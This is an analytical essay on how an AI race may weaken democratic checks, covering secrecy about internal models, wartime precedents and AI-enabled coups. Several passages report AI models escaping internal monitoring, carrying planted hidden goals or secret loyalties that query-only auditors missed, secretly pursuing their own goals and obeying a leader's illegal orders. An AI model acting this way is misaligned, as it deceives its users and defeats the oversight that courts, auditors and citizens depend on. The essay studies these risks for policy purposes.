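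If companies kept their newest models internal, outsiders would be judging AI by older ones. Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Stix and colleagues admit that there was no public evidence on how carefully companies test models before using them internally, and this lack of evidence is part of their complaint. They worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build the next one, and about a company gaining great power before outsiders notice.

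Their first reason for concern has since become much stronger. In the spring of 2025 they could cite Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies and did a growing share of their research. The evidence for their prediction that companies would withhold their best models is more mixed. Companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, but they have kept releasing new ones every few weeks or months because they also compete for customers. They also publicise some of what the unreleased models can do. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting results by an internal version of Claude on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers could check those results, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish and when.

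Existing law may cover more of companies' internal use of AI than they assume. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and bills on AI, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Makers of dangerous chemicals, pesticides and biological agents already have to tell regulators about some of their work before a product reaches the market. Stix and colleagues propose that AI companies tell selected staff and government agencies what an internal model can do, how they have tested it and what safeguards it has. They suggest that governments might offer help with energy and security in return. This would narrow the gap in knowledge between a company and the state, but it would not inform the public.

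### Mythos and the National Security Agency

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. Within about two months, the company released the public version, Fable 5, with added safeguards. This gap was short, but even two months can matter when a model finds weaknesses faster than people can repair them.

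Early in June, press reports relayed by The Cairo Review said that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably to attack them later. The agency defends American government networks and also breaks into foreign ones, and a powerful model makes the two jobs harder to reconcile. A flaw in widely used software is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it. If the NSA wants to exploit the flaw in China, it has a reason not to tell the software's maker, which would leave every American who uses the same software exposed. There is no public evidence that the NSA has held back a flaw that Mythos found, but it makes such choices in secret, and the people they greatly affect will never hear of them.

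The NSA's director also uses classified tests to decide which new models the government asks to see before release. Publishing a detailed test of hacking or pathogen-making would give criminals a useful guide and let developers train their models to pass it. But independent scientists cannot find the mistakes in a test they have never seen. In 1970 a Pentagon task force, cited by the Moynihan Commission, warned that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good "by stifling critical discussion and review". The NSA is also an awkward choice to run the tests, because it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

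Even basic facts about government testing have not always stayed public. The Cairo Review notes that the Commerce Department published a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined its voluntary testing programme, but soon took it down. It attributes the removal to the sensitivity of the subject and to arguments within the government over how to respond to Mythos.

### Whether it is enough to find out later

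The political scientist Michael Colaresi gives the best reason to think that a democracy can race in secret and remain a democracy. His book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) starts from the dilemma that secrecy helps democracies defeat their enemies, but anyone who can hide information from a rival can also hide it from citizens. According to the book's description on NetGalley, this power contributed to Watergate and to domestic spying in France, Norway and Canada.

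Citizens who cannot tell a necessary secret from a cover-up have reason to withhold their support, which weakens the country in its contest with the rival. Colaresi proposes that legislators with the power to investigate, courts applying freedom-of-information laws, and a free press review decisions once the rival can no longer benefit from knowing about them. Officials who expect this review will behave better in the meantime, and citizens can trust them without being told everything. Colaresi compares democracies with stronger and weaker oversight of national security and finds that stronger oversight tends to go with more public support for defence, higher military spending and more success in international disputes.

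If he is right, a supporter of racing should want strong oversight for the sake of winning. But the evidence is correlational, and countries with good oversight may also have other advantages, such as competent officials and citizens who already trust them. Oversight can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Helga Hernes, a former head of the Norwegian parliament's committee overseeing the secret services, writes in a review of the book that politicians and citizens in all democracies often prefer not to know about covert operations.

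Slow disclosure is a bigger problem for AI. The public waited 21 years for the main plutonium report and about 40 for the accident report that the Supreme Court would not read. Even the ten-year limit the Moynihan Commission proposed would be far too long. A 2036 inquiry into how the government used Mythos in 2026 would be studying a model that had been obsolete for about nine years, and most of the officials responsible would have left.

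Rapid progress could allow earlier review of how a government used AI. If a model is out of date within a year, its technical details will soon be of little use to a rival, so the government could open the files on the model's use after two years instead of ten. But the effects of a bad decision may last much longer than the model. Review also deters only people who expect courts and legislatures to still have power over them when it happens, and a small group with exclusive access to superintelligence might not expect that.

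The alternative is to let independent people inspect the work while it is going on. In 2026 two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. METR published the findings in October, about three months after the period they described, which is much faster than anything in the atomic programme. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. However, the researchers had access because OpenAI gave it to them. In a classified programme they would need clearances, which the executive branch could withdraw from anyone who became inconvenient, as it did with Oppenheimer.

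### What would stay secret without a race

Much of this secrecy would be sensible even if nobody were racing. In the 43 simulated AI races that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most common moves. A terrorist group could misuse a stolen model whether or not China was competing with America. A country that agreed to slow down would also need strong security, because it would gain nothing from slowing down if a thief sold the weights to someone who had not agreed.

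The case for protecting model weights is stronger than it ever was for most atomic secrets. Wellerstein notes that a written description of a bomb is of little use without skilled people, scarce materials and a huge industry, whereas a computer virus's code is itself the weapon. Model weights are much more like the virus. A thief would still need suitable chips to run them, but could skip the years of research and the cost of training. Knowledge of how to train a model is more like the description of a bomb, since a rival would also need chips, data and engineers.

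So d, the decline that racing causes, should exclude the guards around the weights but include secrecy about how capable the best models are, how they did in safety tests, and who may use them and for what. Most of this information is of little use to a thief but very useful to a competitor, who can learn from it how far ahead the leader is and which methods are working. Under restraint, the incentive for secrecy would largely reverse, because rivals that had agreed to slow down would have to show each other some of these facts to prove they were keeping their word.

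Anthropic's handling of Mythos roughly fits this division. It kept the weights to itself and told the public what the model could do and why it was dangerous. The public learned of the NSA's use of the model from press reports.

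## How rivalry weakens or strengthens checks on leaders

Secrecy protects leaders from people who would object if they knew what was going on. But even people who know may be powerless if a leader can ignore the courts, legislatures, local governments, newspapers and officials that normally set limits. These checks are a large part of what supporters of racing value in a democracy, so the value premium falls if rivalry weakens them. The wars and rivalries of the past two centuries offer some evidence that rivalry harms these checks less than a critic of racing might expect, although some of the reasons may not apply to AI.

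### How a threat moves power to the executive

A foreign threat weakens the opposition's bargaining position with the leader. *Territorial threats and domestic institutions* (Gibler, 2012) explains that the public unites against the threat, looks to the state for security and becomes intolerant of dissent, which makes it hard for the opposition to resist the leader. Over time, the leader can write new powers into the country's institutions unopposed. Public fear may pass within a year or two, but legislatures often struggle to regain powers they have given up.

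Emergency laws weaken checks on leaders fastest. On May 22, 1940, with German forces already on the French coast of the English Channel, the British Parliament took one day to pass a law giving the government control over all persons and property. The Home Secretary could already imprison people without trial. The main parties formed a coalition and put off elections until after the war. But the emergency ended, and voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, less than three months after victory in Europe.

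Judges are reluctant to overrule the military's assessment of a danger. In 1942 the US Army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Fred Korematsu refused to leave and challenged his conviction. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in 1944, accepting the army's claim that it had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. Government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army, and in 1983 a federal judge overturned the conviction.

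Legislatures sometimes hand over power willingly. In August 1964, after reports of two North Vietnamese attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use whatever force he thought necessary in South-East Asia. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2. The second attack almost certainly never happened. By the time Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, more than 50,000 Americans had died in the war.

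Governments can also treat opponents as traitors. Eugene Debs, the Socialist candidate who won 6% of the presidential vote in 1912, gave a speech against the First World War in June 1918. A federal court sentenced him to ten years in prison under the wartime espionage law. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in March 1919, four months after the fighting stopped, and Debs stayed in prison until the end of 1921.

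In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs explains why such powers often outlast the emergency. Government expands quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, a pattern Higgs calls a ratchet. New agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, later presidents cite the precedents, and the public gets used to a government that does more. In 1973 a Senate committee found four presidential declarations of national emergency still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. A president could use some 470 special powers during such an emergency. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, is a Korean War law that Congress has repeatedly renewed.

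Governments do not always keep the powers they gain in wartime. The Sedition Act of 1918 made it a crime to use abusive language about the U.S. government or flag, and Congress repealed it two years later. But Congress kept the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors still use.

### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

The political scientist Harold Lasswell imagined where this might lead in "The Garrison State", published in 1941. He had watched Japan bomb Chinese cities, and he thought air power would expose whole populations to the dangers soldiers face. Governments would then organise all of society for war. Specialists in violence would take over from businessmen and politicians as the ruling group, plebiscites would replace contested elections, and everyone would have to work. Lasswell offered this as a possibility to guard against rather than a forecast.

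The Cold War seemed likely to produce such a state in America. According to federal budget records, national defence took about 3.5% of American output in 1948 and about 14% in 1953, when it also made up more than two-thirds of federal spending. Its share of output was between 7% and 9% in the 1960s, fell below 5% in the late 1970s and rose to about 6% in the mid-1980s. No earlier American government had spent so much on its armed forces for so long without a world war.

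*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) asks why this spending did not turn the country into a militarized state. It examines five ways the government drew military strength from society between 1945 and about 1961: raising money, raising soldiers, producing arms, paying for military research, and supporting the industries that defence depended on. In each case, influential people proposed a plan that would have required a more intrusive central state, and the plan was rejected. President Truman, for example, repeatedly asked Congress for compulsory military training for all young men. Congress never adopted it and relied instead on a selective draft.

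Friedberg gives two main reasons. American institutions divide power, so a president who wanted more money or soldiers had to persuade Congress. Americans also distrusted a strong state, which weakened any proposal that opponents could call statist. Many of the officials in charge shared this distrust. President Eisenhower feared that resisting the Soviet Union might itself create a garrison state, and he held down military budgets that his advisers wanted to raise.

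The political scientist Stephen Krasner offers another explanation, that nuclear weapons let a weak government have a formidable military. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and still built an enormous state-run war economy, and that American planners seriously proposed combining nuclear weapons with a much bigger mobilisation. This shows that the weapons did not determine the outcome. They may still have made it possible, since a country that had to match the Soviet army soldier for soldier would have found it harder to refuse universal training.

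Many historians think the United States did build something like a garrison state. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg with Michael Hogan, who takes that darker view in *A Cross of Iron*, his history of the Truman years, but concedes that things could have been much worse. Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Friedberg compares the American state with the bigger one that many influential people thought the country needed to survive. But the race effect, d, compares the country with what it would have become without a rival. Against that baseline, the Cold War clearly changed the United States, though less than Lasswell feared.

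The limits that Friedberg describes worked better where the government needed something from millions of people, such as taxes or a year of military training, than where it needed only a small staff and a secret budget. Truman created the National Security Agency in 1952 by a classified order, and there was no public debate comparable to the one over military training when presidents acquired sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

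Friedberg also thinks restraint helped the United States win, because it kept the economy inventive and the public willing to go on paying. If he is right, a country does not always have to give up its character to improve its chance of winning. In the earlier formula, the checks that kept up V_A, the value of an American victory, would also have raised p, the chance of one.

### What the statistical studies found

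One country's experience proves little. *In the Shadow of War* (2009) noted that political scientists had paid little attention to the long-run effects of conflict on liberal democracy. Existing studies reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from disputes over land. *Outside-In* (Gibler 2010) measures centralization by counting veto players, the people or institutions that can block a policy change, and finds that countries facing threats to their home territory tend to lose them. In later posts for the politics blog the Monkey Cage, Gibler reported that a rivalry over territory cuts the number of checks on the executive by more than 5% a year, a rate that would remove about half of them in fourteen years. Gibler also reported that a dispute over homeland territory leads the average country to add more than 100,000 soldiers,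 and that troop increases of this kind are associated with a 20–30% rise in repression over the next three years.

In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler found that democracy failed more often where the threat to a country's territory was high. They studied every democracy that had a land neighbour between 1946 and 2016, and estimated the threat to each one's territory whether or not fighting broke out.

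Studies of war itself find much smaller effects. *A Test for Reverse Causality in the Democratic Peace Relationship* (Mousseau and Shi, 1999) compared countries' institutions before and after the approach of war, using wars between 1816 and 1992 that involved neighbours or major powers. It found that countries, including those that were already democracies, were about as likely to become more democratic as more autocratic. *Does Peace Nurture Democracy?* (Reiter, 2001) looked at changes from one kind of regime to another and also found only a limited effect. War could hold back a transition to democracy, but Reiter did not find that it made existing democracies collapse.

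Gibler argues in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) that studies like these look too late, because war is usually the last stage of a long quarrel and the leader may have gathered power years earlier in anticipation. That is a reasonable criticism, although Mousseau and Shi did look for changes in the run-up to war. A better reason for caution is that they relied on broad measures of a country's institutions. As they point out, a country can restrict civil liberties or postpone an election without becoming an autocracy. Such a study could record no change in American institutions while the army was forcing Japanese Americans from their homes.

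A threat can also improve government. *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* (Artabe, Chapa and colleagues, 2023) studied countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, from 1980 to 2016. It found that threats directly increased torture, political imprisonment and similar abuses by giving leaders an excuse to attack opponents. But threats also pushed states to collect taxes and run their bureaucracies better, and more capable states abused people less, perhaps because they could pay and supervise their police. The benefit was small, offsetting only about 7% of the direct harm in one version of the analysis.

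Dictatorships also respond differently from one another. Åsblad (2022) found in *Danger all Along* that between 1960 and 2009, autocracies built stronger states in response to a neighbour's rearmament only if the ruler shared power with other members of the elite. A dictator who fears a coup prefers loyal officials to competent ones. A race could therefore make one autocratic rival more capable and another only more suspicious.

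The strongest of these results have little bearing on the United States, because they concern armies and borders. Gibler describes America as having "friendly neighbors and fish on their borders" and treats it as a virtual island. Even a dispute over islands, such as the one between China and Japan, should centralize power less than a dispute over bordering land, because no foreign army is inside the country. On this theory, competition with China over AI should have rather little effect on America's institutions. The theory has limits, however. In 2012 Gibler suggested that China might loosen central control as its neighbours became less threatening, but in 2018 China abolished its presidential term limits.

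### Why a race is a different kind of threat

Even a strong correlation between foreign threats and weak checks on leaders would leave the cause uncertain. Threats may weaken democracy, but undemocratic governments may also start more quarrels. Or a third factor may cause both, as when a badly drawn border leads to war and to a large army that keeps a dictator in power. Researchers can't assign enemies to countries at random, so they compare the same country before and after a threat appears or adjust for other differences between countries.

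The same difficulty arises with AI. A president who already dislikes limits on his power may be keener to race and quicker to call the rival a mortal danger. If checks then weaken, the race may be a pretext for changes he would have made anyway. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes the world's democratic gains since 1978 as eradicated. Much of that decline came before governments were competing to build advanced AI, so d should not include all of it.

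A race to advanced AI also differs from the conflicts that researchers have measured:

| | Major war | Rivalry over territory | Race to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What citizens fear | Death, invasion or defeat | Losing land to a neighbour | A future danger that few can observe |
| What the effort mainly needs | Soldiers, taxes and factory work | Soldiers and taxes | Chips, electricity, capital and a few thousand specialists |
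| What ends it | Surrender or an armistice | A border settlement | Nothing that the two sides have agreed on |

An AI race poses a more abstract danger than an army on the border, so it should frighten people less and may do less to silence the opposition. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to protect state AI laws is consistent with this. But a race also requires little from most citizens, so they may have less reason to pay attention and less leverage over their leaders.

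The nearest precedent is the competition in missiles and space that began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap", but satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The scare led to a civilian space agency and much more money for science. Congress also made students who took federal loans sign a statement disowning subversive beliefs, but dropped the requirement in 1962. None of this permanently weakened Congress or the courts. The case is encouraging but limited as a guide to AI, because a rocket cannot replace the officials and soldiers a president depends on.

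### When rivalry made governments behave better

In December 1952 the US Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to rule against racial segregation in schools. It argued in part that discrimination supplied material for Communist propaganda and made friendly nations doubt America's commitment to democracy. *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), by the legal historian Mary Dudziak, shows how often officials reasoned this way. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in Asia and Africa, where newspapers reported lynchings and segregated restaurants in detail. When the court ruled against school segregation in 1954, the government's radio service broadcast the news to Eastern Europe within the hour.

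Dudziak does not claim that the Cold War created the civil rights movement. In her account, officials also tried to silence people who damaged America's image, because they cared about it. The State Department took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who had criticised American racism while abroad. Foreign pressure favoured reforms that foreigners could see, such as the end of legal segregation, and did less about poverty or housing. Still, rivalry helped to correct one of the worst failures of American democracy, and a fair estimate of d has to allow for such gains.

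Wars have also helped extend the vote to more people. Britain's Representation of the People Act of 1918 nearly tripled the electorate, from about 8 million to 21 million, by including almost all men over 21 and most women over 30. It would have been hard to justify denying returning soldiers the vote because they were too poor. In September 1918 President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate that votes for women were vital to winning the war. The next day the Senate fell two votes short of approving the constitutional amendment, but it approved it the following June.

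Wartime governments sometimes extended the vote to win elections rather than out of gratitude. In 1917 Canada's government wanted to win an election about conscription, so it gave the vote to the female relatives of soldiers and took it from conscientious objectors and many immigrants from enemy countries. *In War's Wake* (2010) finds no clear link between armed conflict and the birth of democracies, though it reports that democracies born out of conflict last longer than others, even after allowing for wealth and region.

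Courts have sometimes resisted a president in wartime. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger American troops. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no such power. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

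Congress took much longer to catch the intelligence agencies. In January 1975, after the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho. It found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters and that the NSA had collected millions of private telegrams over three decades. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The investigation led to a permanent Senate intelligence committee and, in 1978, to a court that had to approve national security wiretaps.

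The Church Committee is good evidence that a democracy can correct itself during a long rivalry, but the correction came late. Some of the programmes had begun in the 1940s and 1950s, and King had been dead for seven years. The correction also came at an unusually favourable moment, when President Nixon had resigned, American troops had left Vietnam, and relations with the Soviet Union were relatively calm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the NSA bypass the court that the committee had helped to create.

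### Whether leaders still need their citizens

Fred Korematsu and the steel companies went to the Supreme Court less than eight years apart, both arguing that the executive was using a war to exceed its powers, and only the companies won. They were rich and could sue immediately. Everyone knew that Truman had seized the steel mills and why, Congress had already rejected the power he claimed, and he was an unpopular president fighting a limited war. Korematsu belonged to a small and distrusted minority during a war for national survival, and the evidence that would have helped him was in the government's files. Nine months after the steel ruling, with the Korean War still going on, the same court refused to examine the secret accident report on a military plane crash. The court's willingness to rule against the executive seems to have depended more on whether the facts were public than on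 how much danger the country faced.

Some of the conditions that helped the steel companies exist in the AI race. Anthropic had the money to sue the Pentagon, and the dispute took place largely in public. One court has ruled for the company and another against it. People whom a government watches or targets with AI would be in a position more like Korematsu's. They might not know what had happened to them, and the evidence would probably be classified.

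Congress has lost some of the leverage it had in the Cold War. Truman needed its votes to introduce universal military training or build bombers, but private investors pay for most frontier AI. The Stargate project alone, announced on President Trump's first full day in office, committed OpenAI and its partners to as much as $500 billion of computing infrastructure, according to Fox News. Private money keeps the government from owning the technology, which Friedberg's anti-statists would have liked. But it also lets the effort grow enormously without Congress approving a budget, so lawmakers who want to impose conditions have to pass a new law.

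The Fox News opinion piece supports the race and its current pace but warns that "urgency is precisely when guardrails disappear". It predicts that Americans will lose freedom through thousands of small decisions, such as letting automated systems decide who receives benefits, rather than through one decree. Such a gradual loss resembles Higgs's ratchet more than Lasswell's garrison state. It could happen without a declaration of emergency, and courts would find it harder to stop than the seizure of a steel mill because there would be no single order to strike down.

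The most important protection in the historical cases was that governments depended on the cooperation of many people. The historian Charles Tilly, whom Friedberg cites, argued that European rulers built modern states to wage war and had to get taxes, conscripts and supplies from their populations. People who could withhold these things could sometimes demand rights in return. John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth trace this bargain in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) and worry that it weakens as military technology replaces mass armies.

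States in 2026 still depend on mass cooperation for most of what they do. They need workers to pay taxes, soldiers to obey orders, and police and civil servants to turn up for work. But the race to build advanced AI needs far fewer people than the world wars did. A walkout by a few hundred leading researchers might slow it, while a strike by bus drivers would hardly affect it. The researchers may be reluctant to walk out, because they are well paid and could be accused of helping China, and a walkout may matter less as AI takes over their work.

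Foreigners may have more influence than most citizens. American AI companies sell their models abroad, and their chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. If customers and allies prefer a supplier whose government obeys its own courts, rivalry could push the United States to behave better, as it did over segregation. The pressure would be weaker if buyers cared mainly about price and performance, or if one country got so far ahead that buyers had no other supplier to choose.

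In the earlier worked example, racing stopped being worthwhile if it added a one-in-five chance that the preferred side would become as bad as its rival. Past rivalries do not support so high a figure for a rich, long-established democracy without an enemy on its borders. After more than forty years of the Cold War, the United States still had working courts and a working Congress, and far more of its citizens could vote. Supporters of racing can fairly cite this, but the partial damage also counts, such as secret surveillance and powers that never lapsed. The Cold War would be a much poorer guide if AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, because carrying out an order would no longer require people who could refuse it.

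## How AI lets fewer people control the winning side

If leaders no longer depend on people who could refuse an order, fewer people would have to agree before someone could direct a state, a company or its AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. AI could openly obey one leader, it could be secretly loyal to someone, or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves.

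### Why a coup needs helpers

In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. In AXRP's August 2025 podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson calls Venezuela the clearest example of an executive coup. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

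Military coups depend on what soldiers expect of each other. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will back whoever seems certain to win. A small part of an army can therefore succeed if the rest believe it is certain to win. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so it is very hard to convince them that a coup will succeed. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need the rest of society to keep working. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

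Officials can refuse too. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned ten months later.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that launching a coup, running Amazon and invading a country all take large numbers of cooperative people today, which limits how extreme anyone's plans can be. AI that only helps soldiers and officials leaves this limit in place, because a leader still needs the people who use it. Davidson thinks this would change when AI and robots can replace those people completely. Strikes would then lose much of their force, since AI could do the strikers' work, and a leader who took power in a coup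 could eventually replace even the allies who helped.

AI will probably replace engineers before soldiers. Davidson observed in 2025 that AI was much better at coding than at controlling robots. So the staff of AI companies may be the first to lose the power to refuse, and they are also the people best placed to see what their employer is training a new model to do.

### AI that openly obeys a leader

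Here, an AI system is loyal to a leader if its developers have trained it to follow that person's orders even when they break the law or go against the interests of the institution it serves. This can happen openly, as in a scenario from Forethought in which a military buys robots to replace its soldiers while tensions rise with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and everyone wants them in service quickly. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

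American law might not prevent this. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would violate the clear intention of the Constitution, which limits the president's control over the military. But he was not confident that the text, read line by line, would make it illegal, because the framers did not have robots in mind.

A president could also staff government offices with obedient AI, which would not require robots. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency tried to dismiss large numbers of federal employees and met resistance, partly because the state still needed someone to do their work. In another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson argues that such dismissals would be much easier if AI loyal to the president could do the work.

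Racing could make it much easier for a few people to control the military, though its effect in government offices is probably small. Without a race, the technology for replacing soldiers would arrive more slowly, and a legislature would have more time to write rules for it. An army that expects its enemy to field autonomous weapons first has a reason to buy its own before anyone has decided whom the weapons should obey, and a president can dismiss requests for legal safeguards as delays that help the enemy. War, or the threat of it, also reduces scrutiny from legislators and the public. But even without a foreign rival, a president would have reasons to want obedient AI, such as pushing through a domestic programme, and an emergency such as a pandemic or natural disaster could also reduce scrutiny.

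Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a "warning shot" for this kind of danger. That is fair in one respect, because a supplier's conditions can help stop a government from using AI as it likes, and the Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's. But the dispute did not involve Claude replacing soldiers or the Pentagon asking for a model that would break the law for the president.

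### AI that is secretly loyal to someone

The head of an AI company has no authority to command an army, so one who wanted the army's AI to obey them would have to keep its loyalty secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who operate, audit and use it. The actor could be a company executive, a foreign state or another powerful person or group.

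Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the person most likely to make a model secretly loyal to them. Doing this today would require a lot of technical work from other people, and somebody would probably notice. If AI did nearly all of the research, few people would be watching. A secretly loyal model could also help build the next generation of models and pass the loyalty on to them, until governments and armies were using models with the same loyalty without knowing it.

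Researchers have already trained simple secret loyalties into models with publicly available weights, and auditors who could only ask the models questions did not detect them. The position paper also reports that a company's frontier model, while in public use, systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Both findings show that a model can favour someone without telling its users. Neither involves a model that comes close to being able to plan for years on someone's behalf, and the frontier model's habit was not well hidden, since outsiders noticed it.

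Secrecy makes a model's hidden goals harder to detect. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The team that could only query the model, as most outside auditors do, failed. A company or government that withholds weights and data from all outsiders for fear of spies therefore also prevents the inspections most likely to work.

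Davidson thinks an executive who wants secretly loyal AI faces more technical obstacles than a president who openly demands obedience. Someone might invent a better test for secret loyalty five years later and run it on an old copy of the model. An army also uses hundreds of different systems, built by contractors who check designs, so a secretly loyal model would have to influence many of them without anyone noticing.

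Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised another obstacle. An executive who knows a model can hide its loyalties should worry that it is hiding goals of its own and will betray the plotters. Davidson replied that a company might trust its internal tests, which could be much better than anything outsiders have. But he accepted that plotters would want to spread their AI through the military faster than competitors could, and that fear of losing control of the AI would make them hesitate.

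That fear restrains people less in a race, because companies hurrying to deploy their models everywhere have already decided to accept the risk. Racing companies also test for less time and more quickly replace the engineers who might notice something wrong. But racing could also help expose hidden loyalties, because an army that fears Chinese spies inside American AI companies has a strong reason to check its systems for them, and those checks could also catch an American executive. Without a rival, an ambitious executive would have the same motive to plant a secret loyalty, but more people would probably still be involved in building the model.

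### When only a few people can use the strongest AI

If everyone had equally good AI, people could use it to resist anyone who tried to take over. Forethought expects access to become unequal, both between AI developers and within them.

The number of frontier AI developers may shrink. The cost of training a frontier model was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and researchers Forethought cites expected the largest training run to cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027. Because models are expensive to develop but cheap to provide to each additional customer, frontier AI has some features of a natural monopoly, a market that one large supplier can serve at lower cost than several small ones. A company with a lead could extend it by buying more chips, or by lobbying for limits on its competitors in the name of national security. Governments might also merge frontier AI projects.

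Researchers at an AI company now need access to its best models to do their work. Once AI did the research, they would no longer need access for that purpose. The company might also restrict dangerous skills, such as hacking or weapons design, to a few employees. Its chief executive or a head of state could still demand unrestricted use, and could then get advice on law, strategy and propaganda that opponents could not match.

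The length of this advantage depends on how long developers hold a model before releasing it. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when Forethought published its study the following April. The gap between Mythos and its public version in 2026 was about two months. These delays have not obviously grown, but a delay of the same length matters more when progress is faster.

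Forethought illustrates this with Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much AI progress as three years did at recent rates. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

The estimate comes from a model of how improvements in AI software lead to further improvements, which Davidson ran many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. One input was the limit on how efficient AI software could become. He estimated it by interviewing people about possible improvements and having others review the results. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he agreed with a critic that he should have used a much wider range for this limit, which would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely. The 40% is therefore based on informed guesses,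 and the remaining 60% covers slower progress. Davidson does not appear to have published a revised figure by late 2026, when AI had not yet taken over all of the leading companies' research.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that an acceleration in AI progress driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. If the acceleration also depended on designing better chips and building more factories, they argue, many countries and industries would share in it.

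Racing makes exclusive access to the best AI more dangerous mainly by speeding up AI progress and by giving governments a reason to limit who may develop or use the best models. At the ordinary pace, a model that stays internal for a year gives its users a year's advantage. At the pace in Davidson's estimate, which is nine times faster, a two-month delay gives them an advantage worth eighteen months of ordinary progress. Access would be restricted even without a race, because the best AI would be expensive and have dangerous capabilities, and a cautious developer could delay release further to test for longer.

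### A four-month lead at home and abroad

A lead over other companies in the same country has different effects from a lead over a foreign rival. Suppose an American company, X, fully automates its research and then advances nine times as fast. Its competitors do the same after a delay. The table compares two cases once everyone has automated, and gives each lead as the time that progress would have taken at the old pace.

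| | Other American companies two weeks behind, China four months behind | Other American companies and China all four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| X's lead over China | 3 years | 3 years |
| X's lead over other American companies | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Who else in America has comparable AI | Other companies and their customers | Nobody |

The United States is equally far ahead of China in both cases. In the first, the Pentagon can buy from several companies, use one company's models to inspect another's, and refuse X's terms. Congress and the courts can get independent advice about what X's models can do. In the second, the government depends on X for both the technology and any judgement of whether it is safe to use. Suppose instead that China is two weeks behind X while the other American companies are four months behind. America would have little advantage over China, but X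 would still have no American equal.

How much racing concentrates power within a country depends heavily on how that country races. The argument for racing requires only a lead over China. Chip export controls can lengthen that lead without widening the gaps between American companies, whereas giving one company most of the country's chips would also put it further ahead of the others.

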